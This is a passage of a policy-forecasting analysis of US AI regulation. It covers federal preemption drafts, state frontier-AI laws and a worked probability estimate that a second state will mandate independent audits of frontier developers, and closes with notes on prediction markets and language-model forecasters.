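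In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state rules. Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order, according to the Office of Sen. Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed preemption proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft.

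That draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave regulation of AI use to the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a document from Trahan's office, California's law requiring summaries of training data would be preempted, while the frontier-developer laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The bill's text does not distinguish between preempted and federalized laws, but a company would still have to publish a safety framework because the draft copies that duty into federal law. Forecasters therefore have to check, for each provision, whether the federal bill replaces the state rule or only removes it.

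The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in a similar federal plan from OpenAI depend on methods that don't exist yet. If preemption took effect before those methods were ready, companies could be free of the state duty for a while without a federal one to replace it.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Latest status |
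|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about model development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides state law on three specific functions | In House committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Draft |
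| Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Discussion draft |

The July bill kept the frontier-developer parts of the June draft but narrowed its preemption (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The September draft paired preemption with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The last three rows come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the absence of preemption in all three bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

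None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Little time is left before the current Congress ends in January and Democrats take control.

Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably displace Trahan's bipartisan deal. That forecast is half right so far. Trahan's bill is still one of the leading proposals, but Obernolte is not formally on the revised version, and its treatment of state law has changed.

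### What the 99–1 vote predicted

The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium correctly suggested that a moratorium without federal rules would not pass, and the attempt to put one in the defense bill failed five months later. But the vote was a poor guide to whether senators would accept preemption in exchange for federal rules.

In the spatial model, a roll call is a choice between two outcomes, which here were no moratorium and a moratorium without a federal standard. The Senate did not vote on a third outcome, preemption combined with federal rules. A senator who liked that option best and the moratorium least would have voted with the 99.

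Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who co-sponsored the amendment, seems to have been such a senator. She said that states must stay free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. In March 2026 she proposed a single federal rulebook to replace at least part of state AI law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, also welcomed the vote as a chance to work on a federal framework, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

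The individual votes are also hard to interpret. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, was the only senator to vote the other way, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. An ideal-point model that included this roll call would put Cruz on Cantwell's side and Tillis alone on the other. The House vote in May can instead make opponents of the moratorium look like supporters, because members who passed it were voting on an entire budget.

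In July 2025, the senators' explanations of their votes were more useful to a forecaster than the tally. The explanations suggested that the next serious proposal would combine preemption with federal rules, as the drafts of June and September 2026 did.

### Whether the executive order changed what states did

According to Levy, the White House had not indicated by mid-June 2026 that it had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money under the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. But Babwah Brennen's count of enacted laws was about 10% lower on 1 July 2026 than a year earlier. The order might explain part of that drop, although the share of AI bills becoming law was already falling before Trump signed it.

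Individual states give better evidence than these totals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the dates support that claim for only one of the three states.

| State | What happened | Could the order explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | A bill modeled on the California and New York laws stalled | Probably; the White House sent lawmakers a memo opposing it |
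| Florida | The House refused to advance the governor's AI bill | Partly; the speaker said Trump wanted federal control |
| Colorado | Lawmakers replaced the 2024 law with a narrower one | Doubtful; they were trying to soften it in 2025 |
| Texas | Passed its main AI law in 2025 | No; the law predates the order |
| Illinois | Passed its frontier-developer law almost unanimously | No restraint visible |
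| Connecticut | Passed rules on chatbots and AI in hiring | No restraint visible |

The White House intervened directly against the Utah bill with a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill stopped advancing after the memo, though it might have failed anyway. Utah also passed a separate requirement that developers embed data showing when AI has made or altered content.

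The White House had said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed chatbot rules this year, which is consistent with that exemption. Florida's bill stalled even though it included parental controls over children's chatbots, a kind of rule the exemption covers. The speaker may have read the order more broadly than the White House did, or had other reasons for opposing the governor's bill.

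These cases suggest that the order discouraged some Republican-led legislatures and had little effect on Democratic ones. No Republican-controlled state has adopted a frontier-developer law, but the Utah bill shows that legislators in one such state were interested and met resistance from a president of their own party. That resistance could weaken. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI changed their tone after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. A forecasting model fitted to the 2026 sessions would attribute the absence of Republican adopters to the states themselves, even if White House opposition that spring was the main cause.

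### Rules that no roll call recorded

On 12 June 2026, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. No legislator voted on the withdrawal. The department used powers Congress had delegated years earlier, and the votes on that delegation contain no information about AI models.

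A base rate is little help in forecasting an event that has never happened. The rule of succession is a crude remedy that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In the roughly 42 months between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, the government never forced a company to withdraw a released model. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 44 chance (2.3%) of a forced withdrawal in the next month and about a 22% chance in the next year. Starting the count in August 2018, when the current export-control statute became law, lowers the yearly figure to about 11%. Neither number is reliable, but both are better than a forecast of zero, which would have received an infinite penalty under log loss.

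The usual methods also can't track the government's testing framework. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary arrangement under which agencies could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the Lawfare article says. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which leaves no text to compare.

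The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. If they meet that deadline, the largest American developers will have auditors two years before the first Illinois audits are due, but a dataset of enacted laws would not show any federal audit requirement in 2026. The auditors' work may differ from what Illinois requires, and no statute sets a penalty for missing the deadline.

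Congress may later write these practices into law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If Congress passed the act in 2027, a diffusion study would date the rule about a year too late.

### Other records that could stand in

Agencies, lobbyists and government buyers leave records of their own. None of the enactment, voting or diffusion models described earlier uses them.

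| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agency dockets | Proposed rules, public comments, final rules | Rules that skip the proposal stage, letters to single companies |
| Lobbying reports | Who lobbied, on which bills, before which bodies | Which side they took, spending on each bill |
| Procurement terms | Conditions that a company must meet to sell to the government | Classified contracts, companies that don't sell to it |

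Dockets, the public files of agency proceedings, are most useful for forecasting when an agency proposes a rule and waits for comments before finishing it, because they can show opposition early. Agencies seldom give such notice of export controls. The November 2026 chip rule was an interim final rule, which agencies issue before collecting comments. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement by writing to one company.

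Federal lobbying reports are filed quarterly, up to 20 days after the quarter ends. A company that began lobbying on the FRONTIER Act in late July would not have had to report it until October. The reports also exclude advertising aimed at voters, so a forecaster who used only lobbying reports would have missed the advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran in Massachusetts just before the June draft came out. The advertisements urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

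Procurement terms can spread a rule quickly, since a company may prefer to change its product for every customer rather than maintain a separate government version. OpenAI's plan includes a condition on government purchases, which it calls a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the gate, like the audits, relies on deliverables that nobody has produced. A forecaster could watch for those deliverables first.

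All three records usually omit actions that were considered and dropped, such as executive orders a president never signed and agency letters nobody sent. Researchers therefore can't calculate a base rate from them, as they can from legislative records, which include failed bills. Plans occasionally become public early, as when Matsui's office sent its letter objecting to a proposed executive order on state AI laws 15 days before Trump signed one.

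### Forecasts that change the outcome

Lobbyists, drafters and officials act on the same trackers that forecasters read. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills as a reason for a single federal standard, which would end that state lawmaking. His figure counted introduced bills, most of which fail. Hayden (2026) points out in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that only 26 of the 136 AI laws in MultiState's 2025 count directly regulated AI companies.

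The Great American AI Act is an example of this effect on a single text. Twelve days after its release, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, Axios reports. Trahan's office says in a release on Capitol Releases that the sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and narrowed its preemption. By December, the revised FRONTIER Act did not preempt stronger state laws. The June wording would have been a wrong forecast of the final law, in part because publishing it gave opponents a specific text to oppose.

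A published forecast can also lower a bill's chance of passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 points of published probability prompts enough lobbying to cut that chance by 5 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, and publishing 30% would lower it to 45%. Only a published forecast of 40% would match the bill's resulting chance, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40.

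The effect can also run in the opposite direction, when companies that believe a rule is inevitable stop fighting it and start shaping it. Ordinary backtests miss both effects because the model's forecasts weren't public when the past bills were pending. A forecaster can reduce this distortion in a test by keeping the predictions secret until the bills pass or fail, but then companies can't use them to prepare.

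## A worked forecast: will a second state require outside audits?

Illinois is the only state that makes frontier developers hire independent auditors. As of early December 2026, there is about a 43% chance that another state will enact the same kind of requirement by the end of 2027. That figure combines the methods described so far, and it depends more on California than on any other state.

Some of the numbers behind the forecast come from counts or published studies. Others are judgments, and another careful forecaster could reasonably choose different values. The judgments affect the result more.

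### Wording the question

A forecaster first has to check whether a second state already requires outside audits. California's new laws do not require developers to hire auditors, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. The article's summary says only that the laws establish standards for audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered people and companies from conducting AI audits.

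Virginia's HB 797 only asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. On 1 December, CCIA summarized the year's state AI laws and mentioned frontier audits only in Illinois. The question is therefore still open:

> Will a US state other than Illinois enact, between 8 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, a law that requires developers of frontier AI models to engage an independent outside auditor?

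Several rules settle the cases that people might argue about:

- The date that counts is when the bill becomes law, even if the audits start years later. A court order that blocks the law afterward doesn't change the answer.
- The duty must be compulsory. Standards, registries and legal protection for companies that choose an audit don't count.
- The law can define frontier developers in any way that picks out the makers of the most capable models. One new California bill targets the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), so a test based on 10^26 operations could wrongly exclude it.
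- Audits of chatbots alone don't count. Steptoe (2026) lists two California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require them.
- The auditor must be independent of both the developer and the state. A developer may have to choose from a state list, but a visit by state inspectors doesn't count.

The official text of the law decides the answer, not news coverage of it.

### A base rate

The share of state AI bills that become law, about 12% in 2025, is a poor starting point here because it applies to a single bill on any AI topic, while this forecast is about whether any other state will enact one specific provision.

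A closer reference class is the four serious attempts to impose audits on frontier developers. California's SB 1047 passed with an audit requirement in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Legislators removed audits from California's SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act became law without them. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in 2026. One of the four attempts succeeded, or 25%. The count is measured, but treating the several Illinois bills as one attempt is a judgment.

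Another approach is to look at how quickly other new technology laws spread to a second state. Illinois acted in July 2026, so the deadline allows about 18 months. Frontier disclosure, biometric privacy and companion chatbot laws each reached a second state within that time. Babwah Brennen reports that California and New York both passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and 14 more states did in 2026. Breach-notification and consumer privacy laws took more than two years, so three of the five types of law, or 60%, spread within 18 months.

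The 60% is probably too high, since all five kinds of law are memorable. Only about half of the ballot measures in Jordan's sample reached a second state. The two reference classes put the starting estimate between 25% and 60%, and evidence from individual states is needed to narrow that range.

### The states that could act

California's new legislative session opened on 7 December 2026 with several bills on frontier AI. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes one of them, the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend state rules to more companies and to model development. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) probably describes the same bill, a measure by Senator Jerry McNerney for continuous oversight by outside evaluators.

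Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require independent verification of monthly safety reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports it. Either bill could resolve the question as yes.

The table lists the other candidates. Every percentage in it is judged.

| State | Reason to include it | Main voting period in 2027 | Party control in 2027 | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
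| California | At least two live bills | January–September | Democratic legislature, new governor | 31% |
| New York | Has a frontier law without audits | January–June | Democratic legislature | 10% |
| Connecticut | Has some frontier duties | January–June | Democratic legislature | 5% |
| Virginia | Licensing bill for auditors expected | January–February | Democratic | 4% |
| Massachusetts | Frontier bill failed in 2026 | Session runs to 2028 | Democratic legislature | 3% |
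| Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah | Frontier bills in 2026, none enacted | Mostly January–spring | Republican, except Michigan (divided in 2026) | 4% together |
| Other 40 states | No known bill | Mostly January–June | Mixed | 6% together |

New York's governor can take until December to act on a bill that passes in June, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act, so a bill could pass in time and still not be signed by the deadline. Connecticut's SB 5 already covers large developers, with thresholds similar to those in Illinois (Duball and White, 2026, *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York*). Those developers must let employees report risks anonymously. Senator James Maroney, the bill's main negotiator, called it a start and said there was more work to do. Virginia gets only 4%, despite its active interest in auditing, because its expected bill would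 license auditors without necessarily requiring anyone to hire one.

The starting point for the last row is Jordan's finding that a state had a 0.3% chance of adopting a given ballot measure in a given year. Across 40 states, that gives 1 − 0.997⁴⁰, or about 11%. Half of that seems more reasonable, because no audit bill is visible in any of these states. It shouldn't be zero, because surprises happen. MultiState wrote that safety advocates had seemed ready to take a year off from big political fights before Illinois acted late in its session. Another surprise could come in Pennsylvania, where Democrats will hold the whole government for the first time in many years.

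### California, step by step

California has considered two major frontier bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Both reached the governor in the year their sponsor introduced them. Only SB 1047 still contained audits by then, and Newsom signed only SB 53. Two cases are too few to justify a probability of 100%, so the second column applies the rule of succession to each count.

| Step | Record (measured), after smoothing | Adjusted chance (judged) |
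|---|---|---|
| Legislature sends a frontier bill to the governor in 2027 | 2 of 2, or 75% | 60% |
| An outside audit duty is still in it | 1 of 2, or 50% | 65% |
| Governor signs | 1 of 2, or 50% | 80% |
| All three | 19% | 31% |

The probability of the first step goes down because the new bills would require much more than SB 53 did. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. Ambitious bills attract opposition, and California's two-year session lets leaders hold a bill over until 2028 without killing it. But pressure to act is higher than in 2025. Lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for comprehensive safeguards, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.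 Without that pressure, the probability of the first step would be nearer 45%.

The probability for the audit step goes up because AI companies have become more open to audits. Engine reports that OpenAI opposed similar bills before endorsing the Illinois act, which requires audits. Anthropic backed the act too. California also now has a registry of auditors that developers could choose from, which answers the objection that nobody is qualified to do the audits.

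The probability of signing goes up because Newsom objected to SB 1047 over its threshold and later signed both auditor laws. He can't serve another term, though, so his successor will decide in 2027. The 80% signing estimate is the least supported number in the table because that successor has no record of signing or vetoing AI bills.

Past votes change the forecast very little. SB 1047 contained an audit duty and still passed the Assembly with 48 of 80 votes and the Senate with 30 of 40. As in the earlier frontier cases, which bills leaders bring to the floor matters more than how members would vote.

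Copied text is also weak evidence here. The California bills propose auditors inside companies and continuous oversight, while Illinois legislators almost unanimously approved a yearly compliance check. The Illinois votes are therefore weaker evidence about California than they would be if its bills closely copied the Illinois audit section. An amendment adding that section to either of the other two frontier laws would still be easy to draft, because the three laws share so much wording.

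### Combining the states

If the states decided independently, the chance that none of them acts would be the product of the chances that each one doesn't:

0.688 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.49

The chance of at least one adoption would then be 51%. But the states' decisions aren't independent. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly proposed an independently verified pact among AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). A single incident, or a change of mind at OpenAI, could also move several legislatures at once.

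A simple way to allow for this is to assume two kinds of year, each with a 50% chance. In a favorable year, every chance in the table is 1.6 times its listed value, and in an unfavorable year it is 0.4 times that value. Each state's average chance stays the same, but the states tend to succeed or fail together.

| Calculation | Chance of at least one adoption |
|---|---|
| States independent | 51% |
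| Favorable year | 71% |
| Unfavorable year | 23% |
| Average of the two years | 47% |
| After allowing for preemption | 43% |

The 50%, the 1.6 and the 0.4 are all estimates based on judgment. Dependence between states lowers the forecast by only four percentage points because so much of it comes from one state, California. Dependence would matter far more in a forecast of whether five states will act.

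Preemption could stop state audit laws in two ways. First, Congress could bar them outright. The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 would override state AI laws, and a June House draft reported by Roll Call would preempt some of them for three years. Neither has become law, and the three newer proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would leave stronger state laws in force. The forecast uses a judged 3% chance that Congress passes an outright bar in time to stop the states. Second, Congress could come close to passing its own audit rule, which would give states a reason to wait. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Franklin proposed in July, included independent audits in a uniform national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The forecast assumes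 a 10% chance that Congress comes close but fails, and that this would halve the states' chances. That leaves an 87% chance that neither happens. Multiplying 47% by 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.92, gives 43%.

A reasonable range is 25% to 60%. The calculation gives 25% if California has no chance of acting, and 60% if California's chance is 60%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | New forecast |
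|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| California's chance of sending a bill in 2027 falls from 60% to 30% | 34% |
| California's audit duty survives with 90% probability, not 65% | 50% |
| California's chance comes from its record alone (19%) | 36% |
| Chances in all other states halve | 37% |
| States are independent | 47% |
| Chance of an outright federal bar rises from 3% to 20% | 35% |

A nearly sevenfold increase in the chance of a federal bar would change the forecast about as much as halving the chance that California finishes a bill in 2027. The federal change would require Congress to pass a kind of bill that has repeatedly stalled there, while one committee chair who wants another year could delay California. The California timetable is therefore the assumption to watch, and it will become clearer well before the deadline. If a California bill reaches the governor with its audit duty intact,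 the forecast should rise to 80% or more. If leaders hold every such bill until 2028, the forecast should drop to 25%, and lower still as other legislatures finish for the year.

The 43% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.18 if no state acts and 0.32 if one does. A 12% forecast would get 0.01 or 0.77. One outcome can't show which forecast came from the better method, so the three California steps are worth recording as separate forecasts. Each can be scored when it happens or fails, and an error in the 43% forecast could then be traced to the step that caused it.

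### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market sells a contract that pays a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens, so its price can be read roughly as a probability. A forecasting platform averages its users' estimates. Both can reflect information not found in bill texts and votes, such as a lobbyist's sense of what a governor will do, which would have been useful for forecasting earlier AI bills.

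| Question | Answer | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Will SB 1047 become law in 2024? | No | Governor |
| Will SB 53 become law in 2025? | Yes | Governor |
| Will the RAISE Act become law in 2025? | Yes, with 12 days to spare | Governor |
| Will Congress bar state AI laws in 2025? | No | Senate |

Forecasting each of these at the 12% base rate for state AI bills gives an average Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The sample is tiny, but the problem is general because people write questions about bills that are already well known and have a real chance of passing. The base rate for all bills is therefore the wrong benchmark for a prediction market, and beating it is only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

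Long deadlines also distort market prices. A trader who believes the 43% estimate and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 41 cents for a $1 contract that settles 13 months from now. Few people may trade on a narrow provision, in which case the price reflects one or two opinions. A question's wording can also make its resolution misleading. The RAISE Act question resolved as yes on a text that New York repealed three months later, and a loosely written audit question might have resolved as yes in September 2026 because of a headline.

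### Commercial scores and language models

Commercial trackers score the chance that a numbered bill will pass. FiscalNote's published model, about 86% accurate at introduction, predicted floor action, not enactment or whether a particular provision would survive. A subscriber therefore has to combine the scores and estimate whether the audit duty survives. Suppose a tracker gave two California audit bills a 40% chance each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. If the same leaders decided both, it could be as low as 40%. Multiplying by the judged 65% chance that the audit duty survives gives 26% to 42%, before counting any bill that has no number yet. The scores are most useful for updating the first California step as the bills move through committee.

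Language models can read every bill and recognize an audit duty in unfamiliar language, so they can work on the question as worded. Their forecasting record is much harder to judge. In the test by Le and colleagues, a one-line rule beat the basic model, and the better-scoring versions had access to analyses written after the events.

The audit question avoids that problem, because no model trained before 8 December 2026 can have read the answer. A fair trial would give several models the same bill texts and the same question wording on the same day, run each model many times, and store the probabilities before any legislature votes. It would also store a prediction for each state, which would give each model 49 scores from one question. Most of those scores would be for correctly predicting that a state won't act, so the models should be compared with a baseline that gives every state the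 same small probability, not 50%.
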